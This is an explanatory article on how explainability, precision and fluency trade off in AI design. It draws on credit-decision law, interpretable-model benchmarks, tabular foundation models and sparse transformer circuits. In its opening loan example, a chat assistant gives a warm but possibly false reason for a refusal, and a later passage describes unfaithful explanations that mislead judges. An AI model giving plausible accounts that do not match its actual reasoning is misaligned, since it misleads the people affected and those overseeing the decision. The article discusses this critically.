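# Trade-offs between explainability, precision and fluency in AI system design

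## What explainability, precision and fluency are, and why they can conflict

Designers want AI systems to be explainable, precise and fluent. Explainability is how well a person can learn why a system gave a particular output. Precision, also known as structural accuracy, is how exactly the output gets the facts, numbers, logical steps and required format right. Fluency is how natural and well formed the language reads, whether or not it is true. A system can have any of these properties without the others, and improving one can make another worse.

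Some early AI programs largely avoided the problem. MYCIN, a 1970s research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, worked from hand-written rules, so it could explain a diagnosis by listing the rules it had actually used. Most AI systems now learn from data and have no hand-written rules to list. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to recover reasons from these systems.

### A refused loan

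Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a computer model. The model takes in 200 facts about an applicant and returns a number, and the bank lends to anyone who reaches 600. One applicant gets 570 and asks why.

The bank could send her the full scoring formula with her own 200 values filled in. That answer is exact, and she could recompute the 570 herself, but it is useless to nearly every applicant. The bank could instead send a letter with three main reasons: two late payments, a new job, and a credit card near its limit. She can read that in ten seconds and act on it, but it is approximate, since 197 other facts also went into the score. Or the bank could use a chat assistant, which thanks her for applying and explains in warm, well-written sentences that her income was a little low for the amount. This answer reads best, but if the assistant based it on typical loan refusals and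 not on her score, it may be false, and her income may have counted in her favour.

A similar dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should get the mathematical formula and the value the company had assigned her on each factor. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the Vienna court was right, the information she already had was readable but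 inaccurate, because it indicated very good credit standing when the profiling used in the decision had gone against her. The Court of Justice did not settle whether that had happened.

American lenders have to send something like the three-reason letter when they refuse credit. Regulation B, a federal rule, requires them to give the principal reasons, and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says in its official interpretation that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

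### Terms from machine learning

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a score. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the model, a program runs it on examples with known answers, such as old loans and whether they were repaid, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times.

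An interpretable model is a model simple enough in form that a person can follow its working directly. A short list of rules qualifies. So does a points table, which is a sum:

$$\text{score} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Here each $x$ is a fact about the applicant, each $w$ is the number of points that fact is worth, and $b$ is a starting value. With five terms, the whole model fits on a card. An applicant could not follow 200 terms, even though the form would be just as simple, so explainability depends on a model's length as well as its form.

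A neural network is a model made of many simple computing units arranged in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple non-linear function to them, and passes the results on. After several layers, the effect of one input depends on all the others. A late payment might lower one applicant's score by 40 points but barely change the score of another applicant with a steadier income. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) attributes the difficulty of following such models to their size, the kind of internal representations they use, and these interactions between inputs.

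A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by producing one token, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again. This training rewards text that resembles what people write, so language models become fluent easily, but it does not by itself make what they write true. A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its final answer. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, a chain of thought can be part of the model's computation as well as text for people to read.

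An after-the-fact explanation is an account of a model's output produced separately from the computation that gave the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, describes the common forms for text. Highlights give each token of the input an importance score. Free-text explanations are ordinary prose about the decision. (Sun counts chains of thought as a third form of explanation, though they come before the answer.)

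One way to get importance scores is to delete or replace a piece of the input and measure how far the output moves. The bank could do this with its 200 facts, swapping each in turn for a typical value, and report the three that move the score most. For a points table, the 200 separate changes add up exactly to the gap between this applicant's score and the typical applicant's. For a neural network they generally don't, because the facts interact. Sun makes the same point about highlights, that scores for single tokens miss the effects tokens have jointly. The three-reason letter therefore leaves things out, and if the score comes from a neural network, the amounts attached to each reason also depend partly on how the bank chose to measure them.

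### Two conflicts that people run together

Explainability can conflict with accuracy when choosing a model. If the most accurate model available for lending decisions is a large neural network, a bank that insists on a short list of rules will make worse decisions. Crook and colleagues claim that for some real-world tasks, raising a model's performance necessarily lowers its explainability, and vice versa. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that this holds for most real applications.

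An explanation's readability can also conflict with its faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches what the system computed. Here the bank keeps the same model and only chooses what to tell people about it.

One way to tell these apart is to ask what changes for applicants. Replacing the bank's neural network with a five-line scorecard changes who gets loans, while rewriting the refusal letter changes only what applicants believe about the decision. A lender that runs an excellent model but sends misleading letters does well on accuracy and badly on faithfulness. Evidence that scorecards predict default as well as neural networks do would not show that any lender's letters are faithful, and a better method for writing letters would not make a scorecard more accurate.

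Both conflicts can occur at once in a model's chain of thought. The text feeds into the answer, so a developer who trains the model to write more readable reasoning may also change its answers.

### Faithfulness against plausibility

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. It is much easier to achieve than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers kept conflating the two, often without saying which one they had tested.

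Credit rules supply examples of how faithfulness and plausibility can diverge. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on lending with complex algorithms, quotes the official interpretation of Regulation B. If the age of an applicant's car counted against them, the lender has to give that reason even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. That explanation is faithful but not very plausible. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) describes the reverse case. A bank had turned down a mortgage applicant whose current income was sufficient, because it could not reasonably determine that the income would continue. The notice could not cite "insufficient income" because that was not the reason, even though any applicant would have believed it.

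The circular is no longer in force. The CFPB announced the withdrawal of 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), and America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* lists the circular among them. The duty to give the actual principal reasons remains in force because it is in Regulation B. A footnote in the circular still describes the technical problem well: after-the-fact explanations approximate the model, so someone has to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

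An explanation can be true about the world and still be unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes this point about models that reach the right conclusion for reasons other than the sensible ones. For example, a low income is a good reason to refuse a large loan, but if the model refused because of the applicant's postcode, an explanation that cites income hides the bad reason the model used. A convincing explanation also does not mean that the answer is right, since plausibility, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it, does not depend on whether the model was correct.

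All this makes it hard to measure faithfulness by showing people explanations and asking for their judgment. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation matches its reasoning would not need the explanation. They also reject testing whether users make better decisions with explanations than without. They describe a hypothetical system that marks words in a text as important, choosing random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking markings and do better at their task, even though the markings have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. Usefulness is therefore not evidence of faithfulness, but it is still worth measuring, and Sun treats it as a separate quality called utility.

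Tests of faithfulness compare the explanation with the model itself. In an erasure test, the researcher removes the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the output changes. If the explanation is itself a small model, such as a list of rules meant to mimic a neural network, the researcher can measure how often the two agree, which is known as fidelity. If the rules agree with the bank's model on 95% of applications, they give a different decision for one applicant in twenty, and an explanation based on them would describe a decision the model didn't make. Even when the rules give the same decision as the model, they may do so for different reasons.

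Jacovi and Goldberg think some gap of this sort is unavoidable, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so the two will differ on some inputs. They conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, and that trying to settle whether it is faithful, yes or no, is a waste of effort. They are equally skeptical of models described as interpretable by design. Researchers had treated attention, a mechanism inside many neural networks that weights parts of the input, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on this.

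Short explanations are not a problem in themselves. Crook and colleagues separate fidelity from completeness, and note that an incomplete explanation can work better than a complete one, whose length may hide a fault. Leaving 197 minor factors out of a letter is tolerable, but naming a factor that played no part is a different kind of fault, and the reader can't tell from the letter which of the two it contains.

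Language models make this worse because they can write an explanation of anything. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that the way developers trained models at the time favoured plausible explanations over faithful ones, and that the field had no agreed measure of faithfulness to counter this. The measurement problem, at least, remains, as Sun still lists reliable evaluation of explanations among the open challenges.

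### The case for explainability, and the case against paying for it

People who want explainability argue that nobody can tell from an output alone whether a decision was sound, lucky or biased. A developer who can see that a model relies on an irrelevant input can fix it before it does harm. A loan officer or regulator who is supposed to overrule the system needs grounds for doing so. Applicants need reasons too. The Court of Justice reasoned that the right to contest an automated decision does not fully serve its purpose if people cannot first understand why it went against them, and the CFPB circular adds that lenders who know they must explain refusals have less room to discriminate. On trust, *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, claims that users who understand a system's logic are more likely to follow its recommendations. But following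 a system more often is an improvement only if people follow it when it is right and stop when it is wrong, so the explanation has to help them tell the difference.

Critics may accept that explanations are useful but object to losing accuracy for them. If the model people can follow is less accurate, a bank that uses it turns away applicants who would have repaid, and a hospital that uses one misses diseases. Most patients would presumably prefer a correct diagnosis without reasons to a wrong one with them. The OECD post suggests that slightly lower accuracy may be acceptable where consequences are substantial, but errors do the most damage there too. Explanations also cost money, because running explanation methods on models with billions of parameters takes a lot of computing power, and somebody then has to check the results.

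The objection from false reassurance goes further, because it implies that an explanation can be worse than none. Jacovi and Goldberg describe what they call possibly the worst case, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it. The judge might have stayed wary of the prediction without the explanation.

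Much of this disagreement is about things researchers can measure. One is the gap in accuracy between the best model people can follow and the best model of any kind, on the same task and data. Another is how much an explanation changes the number of a system's wrong outputs that people catch.

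## What it costs to use a model people can follow

A bank's loan records usually form a table, with a row for each applicant and a column for each fact about them. Hospital and court records are often tables too. Interpretable models are most likely to do well on tables, because people already understand what the columns mean. Most of the argument about whether such models are less accurate is about this kind of data.

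The argument goes back at least to 2001, when the statistician Leo Breiman published "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures". According to *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019), Breiman gave machine learning two objectives: prediction, or getting the answer right for new cases, and information, or understanding how the inputs relate to the outcome. A bank that only wants to forecast loan defaults can use a model nobody can read, but an economist who wants to know what drives defaults needs one that people can follow.

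The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) later charted the conflict in the call for proposals for its explainable AI programme. The chart placed several learning methods on two axes, performance and explainability, with performance falling as explainability rose. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected that the chart was not based on data. Neither axis had a scale, and it was unclear which algorithms would reproduce the curve. She asked whether it would be fair to compare a 1984 decision tree method with a 2018 deep learning model and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

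Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her actual claim is narrower than the word "myth" suggests. It covers structured data with meaningful columns, after someone has prepared the data properly, and there she says that complex and simple methods often show no significant difference. By complex methods she means neural networks and large collections of decision trees, which people call black boxes because nobody can follow their working. (A company can also make a simple model into a black box by keeping it secret.)

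Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a model of three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. This shows that COMPAS isn't worth its complexity, but a better complex model might still beat the three rules. Her stronger evidence is that standard machine learning tools and interpretable ones predict rearrest about equally well, across many definitions and types of crime. She also suggests that courts keep buying the complicated tool partly because nobody has an obvious way to make money from three rules.

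She also argues that readability can raise accuracy, citing a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records were messy and included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. When the data was held constant, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Larger gains came from reading the models to find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, correcting these and retraining. The most accurate final models were sparse, meaning they used few inputs. This is a participant's account of one project, but the explanation is plausible, and a benchmark on fixed data would not measure the effect.

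Researchers have not settled the matter. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) still describes two opposed camps.

### Why a restriction can cost accuracy, and why it may not

Statistical theory explains how both camps can find examples. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) assume that someone has labelled every model the bank might use as interpretable or not, so they don't need to define interpretability. Requiring interpretability then means choosing only from the models labelled interpretable, and they ask how this smaller choice affects the error.

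Restricting the bank to marked models can affect its error in two ways. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. Every marked model also belongs to the full set, so the restriction either raises this error or leaves it unchanged. Estimation error is the additional error from picking a model using a limited number of past cases. The model that did best on those cases is usually not the best one for new applicants. A large set of flexible models contains many that fit the past cases by luck, so the bank is more likely to pick a bad model from it than from a smaller set.

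The table gives an invented example. Two applicants with identical records can behave differently, so some error is unavoidable. The table counts only the error above that minimum, in percentage points. Each sum lists approximation error first and estimation error second.

| Past loans | Simple models | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 2,000 | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 |
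| 50,000 | 3 + 0.1 = 3.1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

With 500 past loans, the simple models do better by 2 points because the bank doesn't have enough data to choose well among the complex ones. With 50,000 loans, the complex models do better by 1.6 points. The approximation errors stay the same because they depend only on what the models can express. By the usual rule, the estimation errors fall with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as much data makes them ten times smaller.

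If $A$ and $E$ are the two errors for the full set, and $A_I$ and $E_I$ are the same errors for the interpretable subset, the cost of insisting on interpretability is

$$\text{cost} = (A_I - A) - (E - E_I)$$

The first bracket is never negative. The second is the accuracy the bank gains by choosing from fewer models. At 500 loans, the loss in accuracy is $2 - 4 = -2$, so interpretability improves accuracy. At 50,000 loans, the loss is $2 - 0.4 = 1.6$.

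Dziugaite and colleagues derive every possible relation between accuracy and interpretability from this sum. If data are plentiful and no simple model comes close to the best complex one, accuracy and interpretability trade off. If data are plentiful but some simple model is about as good as any, restricting the choice to simple models loses almost no accuracy. If data are scarce, the restriction can reduce estimation error enough to offset or outweigh the accuracy lost by excluding complex models. Researchers who test small datasets and those who test large ones can therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions.

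The theory is less exact than the invented numbers. What it provides is an upper limit on estimation error, which holds with probability $1-\delta$ and shrinks roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of cases and $d$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set is. It is the largest number of cases that the models in the set can label in every possible way. A subset never has a higher $d$ than the full set, so its limit is never worse, but the actual error can lie well below the limit for either. There is also an exception that favours complex models. If the full set contains a model with almost no error, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to $1/m$, which means a hundredfold for a hundred times the data. The complex models may then win even where data are fairly scarce.

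Interpretable models can also take more computing time to find. Suppose the bank wants a rule with three alternatives, such as "refuse if A and B, or if C and D, or if E and F", which a person can read easily. Dziugaite and colleagues point to a proof that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can always find a good rule of this form, even when a perfect one exists. The search becomes feasible if the bank accepts the same logic rewritten as one long list of conditions, each combining three facts. But with 20 yes-or-no facts there are 64,000 possible conditions, and the resulting rule would not be readable.

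Dziugaite and colleagues require that someone decides which models are interpretable without looking at the training data, and they assume that the data stays fixed. The second assumption limits how far their analysis applies to Rudin's grid project in New York, where the team changed the data after reading the models. That would have changed the errors of both the simple and the complex models.

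### Putting a price on it

Bertsimas and colleagues show how to calculate the accuracy lost by using a simpler model on a particular dataset. They treat a model as a series of steps that a person reads. For a points table, each step adds or changes one weight, and for a decision tree, each step adds one question. The simplest measure of how hard a model is to read is the number of steps needed to build it. For each number of steps, a program finds the most accurate model it can. The results form a Pareto front, in which each model is the most accurate at its level of simplicity. The price of interpretability is the accuracy lost by moving along the front towards simpler models.

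They try this on test scores from California schools in 1998 and 1999. They start from an existing model that predicts a school's average score from one fact, the share of pupils who qualify for subsidised lunches. Its error is 0.122, on a scale where always guessing the average score would give 1. The lowest error possible with all ten available facts is 0.095. Four changes bring the model close to it:

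| Change | Error |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.122 |
| Add the district's average income | 0.122 |
| Reduce the weight on subsidised lunches | 0.117 |
| Add the share of pupils learning English | 0.099 |
| Add spending per pupil | 0.097 |

A model with four facts is 0.002 worse than the best one using ten. The first change brings no improvement by itself, but it makes the later ones possible, and a method that chose the biggest improvement at every step would have made a different sequence of changes.

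The increase in error from using a model people can follow depends on which models are compared, and here all of them are weighted sums. If a neural network could reach an error of 0.05 on the same schools, that result would not appear on the front.

The loss of accuracy also depends on what readers want. Bertsimas and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model that predicts a child's age from height and weight. The most accurate formula has an error of 0.25 and gives weight a negative sign, because among children of the same height, heavier ones tend to be younger. Someone who explains this formula by starting with weight has to begin with the absurd claim that heavier children are younger. The error at that stage is 4.74, which is worse than the 2.04 from using no facts at all. Starting with height gives an error of 1.13. If readers insist that the first step be as accurate as possible,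 height alone can reach 0.42, but the two-step model then ends at 0.39 instead of 0.25. Both versions have two coefficients, so counting coefficients would rate them as equally interpretable.

To handle this, the framework scores a model by adding up the errors at every step:

$$L_\gamma = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^k c(m_k)$$

Here $c(m_k)$ is the error after step $k$ and $K$ is the number of steps. A very large $\gamma$ favours the shortest model, and a very small one favours models whose early steps are accurate. Somebody still has to choose $\gamma$, and they can't work out from the data what readers find easy.

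### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Researchers often find that several quite different models predict about equally well on the same table. The collection of all models whose error is within some tolerance of the best one is known as the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In symbols it is

$$\{h : R(h) \le R(h^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

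where $R(h)$ is the error of model $h$, $h^*$ is the best model and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If the set contains an interpretable model, the bank can use that one and lose at most $\varepsilon$. Dziugaite and colleagues credit Lesia Semenova and Rudin with a theoretical tool for identifying whether a simpler model of this kind exists for a given problem.

Semenova, Rudin and co-authors argue that noisy data make it likely that a simple model will be nearly as accurate as a complex one. An example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a simple model would be wrong about 8 applicants in 100 and a complex one about 2, if outcomes followed the records perfectly. Now suppose chance reverses a quarter of the outcomes, because some reliable people lose their jobs and some unreliable ones inherit money. The simple model's error becomes 29 in 100 and the complex model's 26. The gap has halved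 from 6 points to 3, although neither model has changed. Loan defaults and rearrests are noisy in this way, so it is not surprising that simple models do well on them.

The argument implies that a good simple model is more likely to exist, but doesn't guarantee it. Even if one does, the bank may not be able to find it, as the three-alternative rule showed. The choice of $\varepsilon$ also matters, because losing even one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more wrong decisions for a lender with 100,000 applicants.

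### What researchers measured with very small models

In an early comparison, the statistician David Hand found that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets, according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020). If "predictive power" means improvement over guessing, the gap in accuracy can be small. For example, if guessing is right 70% of the time and a complex model is right 90% of the time, a simple model with nine tenths of that improvement is right 88% of the time.

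A team from the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp later ran a larger test, on 90 datasets where the model had to choose between two answers. They limited the simple models to seven elements, meaning seven rules, seven weights, or a similarly small decision tree. The complex models were random forests (large groups of decision trees that vote), support vector machines, neural networks with one hidden layer, and larger versions of the simple models. For each dataset, the team compared the best simple model with the best complex one.

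The complex model outperformed the simple one on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%). The gap was small on most datasets, but the complex model was far ahead on a few and the simple model was far ahead on a few others. The average gap would therefore be a poor guide to the difference on a particular dataset.

The study found that the complex model was more accurate on about 69% of the datasets, but popular accounts of it give a different impression. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, the researchers write that a more explainable model could be used "without sacrificing accuracy" for almost 70% of the datasets. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023), the summary of a magazine version, also gives a figure of 70%. The researchers' statement fits the study's finding only if a small loss counts as no loss, and INSEAD Knowledge doesn't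 explain the figure that way. It is safer to conclude that simple models matched or beat complex ones on about 31% of the datasets and lost by a little on most of the others.

The design probably favoured the complex side somewhat. The team chose the best-scoring model on each side using the test data, and the complex side had up to six types of model against three, so it had more chances to score well by luck. But the team left out boosted trees, which are now the standard method for data in tables and might have widened the gap.

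They also found that the gap was larger on datasets where a straight line separates the two groups badly, and smaller where more of the information in the table was irrelevant, which fits the argument about noise. They partly closed the gap by training the small model to imitate the complex model's answers instead of training it on what actually happened. On average this made the small model slightly more accurate, possibly because the complex model had already filtered out some of the noise. The improvement appeared only on datasets where the complex model had already been ahead.

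*Human knowledge models* tests even smaller models, which use four facts and can be computed by hand. They beat large decision trees and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on two of four datasets. On another, they scored about 5% below XGBoost, which the paper calls "a very negligible difference" that noise would usually hide. That is too generous as a general rule, because whether 5% matters depends on the harm the errors cause. It might matter a lot when a hospital is screening for a serious disease.

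These tests measure a model's interpretability by how many elements it has. The limit of seven comes from psychological research on how many items people can hold in mind, and Rudin cites a similar figure. Counting elements is easy and objective, but it doesn't show that a loan officer understands a seven-rule model, or understands it better than a longer one with more familiar inputs.

### Additive models

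A bank doesn't have to choose between seven rules and a neural network. An additive model keeps the form of a points table but replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

$$\text{score} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

In a points table, every extra late payment subtracts the same number of points. In an additive model, the first might subtract 40 points, the second 15 and the fifth none, and the bank can print the curve so that anyone can look up the deduction. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes points tables as a special case of linear models, which are a special case of additive models. So the best additive model is at least as accurate as the best points table using the same facts, given enough data to find it.

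The most successful additive models use a form of boosting. Boosting builds a model by adding up many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. Ordinary boosted trees mix several facts in a single tree, and after hundreds of trees nobody can follow the result. Explainable Boosting Machines limit each tree to one fact, so the trees for that fact add up to one curve and the whole model remains additive.

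A purely additive model cannot represent interactions between features. For example, it uses a single curve for late payments, which has to be a compromise between applicants with steady incomes and those with irregular ones. Length affects how easily people can follow an additive model as much as it does for a points table, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are simple enough.

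In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe is the largest comparison of interpretable models so far, testing 16 methods on 216 real datasets. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the methods ranked in a clear order, with Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, ahead of the rest. On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no answer, the ranking, including the best method, varied from one dataset to the next.

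Many claims about a trade-off rest on a comparison with one weak simple model. If plain linear regression predicts house prices less accurately than a neural network, the problem may be the choice of interpretable model rather than interpretability itself. Choosing the right model is harder for yes-or-no decisions such as loans. Billa and colleagues tried to predict the best method from properties of the dataset and failed, so a bank has to train several and compare them. They also found that methods that explicitly search for small models took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

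Billa and colleagues did not include black boxes, so their results don't show how much accuracy interpretable models lose. They cite a recent comparison by Kruschel and co-authors that focuses on additive models, and say it provides strong evidence against the presumed trade-off, though over a narrower range of methods.

### Pretrained models for tables

When Rudin wrote in 2018, the strongest methods for tables were boosted trees and random forests, and a neural network had to learn each new table from scratch. Developers have since built pretrained tabular models, of which TabPFN is the best-known family. These neural networks learn from a very large number of tables in advance. A user gives the network a new table of past cases, and it predicts the outcomes of new cases without further training.

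Tabular foundation models have raised the accuracy that an interpretable model has to match. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they typically beat boosted trees by 2 to 4 percentage points, with average accuracies of about 0.85 to 0.88 against 0.83 to 0.86. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar gap across 49 datasets, where TabPFN scored 0.854 and XGBoost 0.828. The difference of 0.026 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.010 to 0.047, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

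Credit is one of the areas where the newer models lead. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares a recent version, TabPFN-3, with CatBoost, the strongest conventional method in the paper's tests. TabPFN-3 was better at ranking borrowers by risk of default on 13 of 14 datasets. It was also better at predicting how much a lender loses when a borrower defaults, on 6 of 7 datasets, though the size of that advantage varied a lot.

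Health data are more mixed. These are scores from *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), where higher is better and 1 is perfect:

| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 ± 0.022 | 0.842 ± 0.028 | +0.014 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 ± 0.041 | 0.901 ± 0.029 | +0.016 |
| Breast cancer | 0.988 ± 0.008 | 0.995 ± 0.005 | +0.007 |
| SUPPORT2 | 0.981 ± 0.001 | 0.979 ± 0.001 | −0.002 |
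| MIMIC | 0.819 ± 0.005 | 0.792 ± 0.010 | −0.027 |
| eICU | 0.792 ± 0.002 | 0.759 ± 0.005 | −0.033 |

On two other datasets, both methods scored above 0.99. TabPFN-3's leads on diabetes and heart disease are smaller than the spread of the scores, so they are weak evidence of an advantage. It trails on MIMIC and eICU, two large collections of intensive-care records, by several times the spread. *TabTune* likewise advises that boosted trees may still be preferable for large, well-labelled problems in a single domain.

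The error decomposition suggests why pretraining would help most on small tables. In the invented example, complex models did worse than simple ones at 500 loans because of their 5 points of estimation error. A network that has already learned from many other tables needs fewer cases to make a good choice. If pretraining cut those 5 points to 2, the complex models' total error would be 3 points, below the simple models' 4. Pretraining may therefore be removing the advantage of simple models where it used to be greatest, when data is scarce.

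### How large the gap is now

The 2025 and 2026 figures compare one kind of black box with another, so they measure the performance lost to interpretability only indirectly. If a good additive model matches boosted trees, as the work cited by Billa and colleagues suggests, it would trail a pretrained model by 2 to 4 points on a typical table but outperform it on records like MIMIC and eICU. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different datasets. A bank that wants a seven-line scorecard should expect to lose somewhat more performance, and far more on an unfavorable dataset.

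Older claims that readable models predict loan default almost as accurately as black boxes need rechecking. INSEAD Knowledge cites a readable model that was just under 1% less accurate than an equivalent black box, but that black box predates TabPFN-3. Rudin's evidence that the two kinds of model predict rearrest about equally well also predates pretrained models of this kind, though the outcome is noisy enough that a large gap would be surprising.

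Benchmark results also depend on the data being entered correctly. Rudin points out that if clerks make mistakes in 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain at least one. The figure is 73% for a form with 130 independent entries, and 2% for a model that needs only two. A complex model that leads by a point or two on clean data could lose that lead in a courthouse, and a benchmark that uses clean data would not show this.

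A bank can use its own records to measure how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a simpler model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, then trying an additive model, and then something more complex, to see how much each step gains. If the additive model is three points more accurate than the scorecard, and the pretrained network adds only another half a point, the bank can use the additive model, give up that half point, and still print the curves showing how each input affects the score.

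## Neural networks: simple by design or described afterwards

Text and images, unlike loan records, don't come in columns that people already understand. A single pixel or letter has almost no meaning by itself, so a points table for pixels wouldn't help anyone understand the model. Developers use neural networks for this kind of data, and usually no simple model has similar accuracy.

Designers can make a neural network easier to understand in two ways. One is to restrict the network during training so that it works more simply, which makes it weaker or increases the computation it needs. The other is to train it without restrictions and build an explanation afterwards, which doesn't affect its accuracy, but the explanation is only approximately right. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* that both kinds of method add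 a lot of computation and may also lose fidelity.

Most of the recent work is on transformers, the type of neural network used in today's language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token separately. The weights are the parameters that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. The activations are the numbers those parts produce for a particular input.

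### Forcing most connections to zero

In an ordinary transformer, most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, known as superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. A neuron that responds to quotation marks may also respond to dates and French verbs, and it connects to nearly everything in the layers around it.

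In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this sharing. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can't take part in many computations at once, so after training it tends to take part in only one.

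To test whether this made the models easier to understand, the team wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible completions. In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest part of the network that can still do it, which researchers call a circuit. The program freezes every other part at its average activation, so those parts cannot respond to the input. It aims for a fixed loss, normally 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right completion a probability of about 86%. The team then counts the connections in each circuit and averages the counts across tasks.

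The quotation mark circuit has nine connections. Early in the network, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where its sign determines which mark the model writes.

On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in an ordinary model with a similar pretraining loss, meaning that both predicted their training text about equally well. Matching the loss was appropriate because a worse model might have smaller circuits just by doing less. But the 16-fold figure doesn't account for the extra computation sparse models need, which is 100 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run.

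With a fixed computing budget, the developer gets a less capable model instead. If the total number of weights stays the same, zeros included, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. This is the same kind of front that Bertsimas and colleagues drew for school test scores. Gao and colleagues moved the whole front by making the model larger. When they added neurons but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, the circuits got smaller and the predictions improved. For example, 1,000 connections average ten per neuron across 100 neurons but only one per neuron across 1,000, and training also has many more places to put them. Training for longer also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

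So far this only works for small models. Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to ever match the ability of the best ordinary ones. Hardware is part of the reason, because AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and these units are inefficient when a few non-zero weights are scattered among zeros. In a comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers says that having to train a new model is a downside, but that they accept it because the circuits are so clean.

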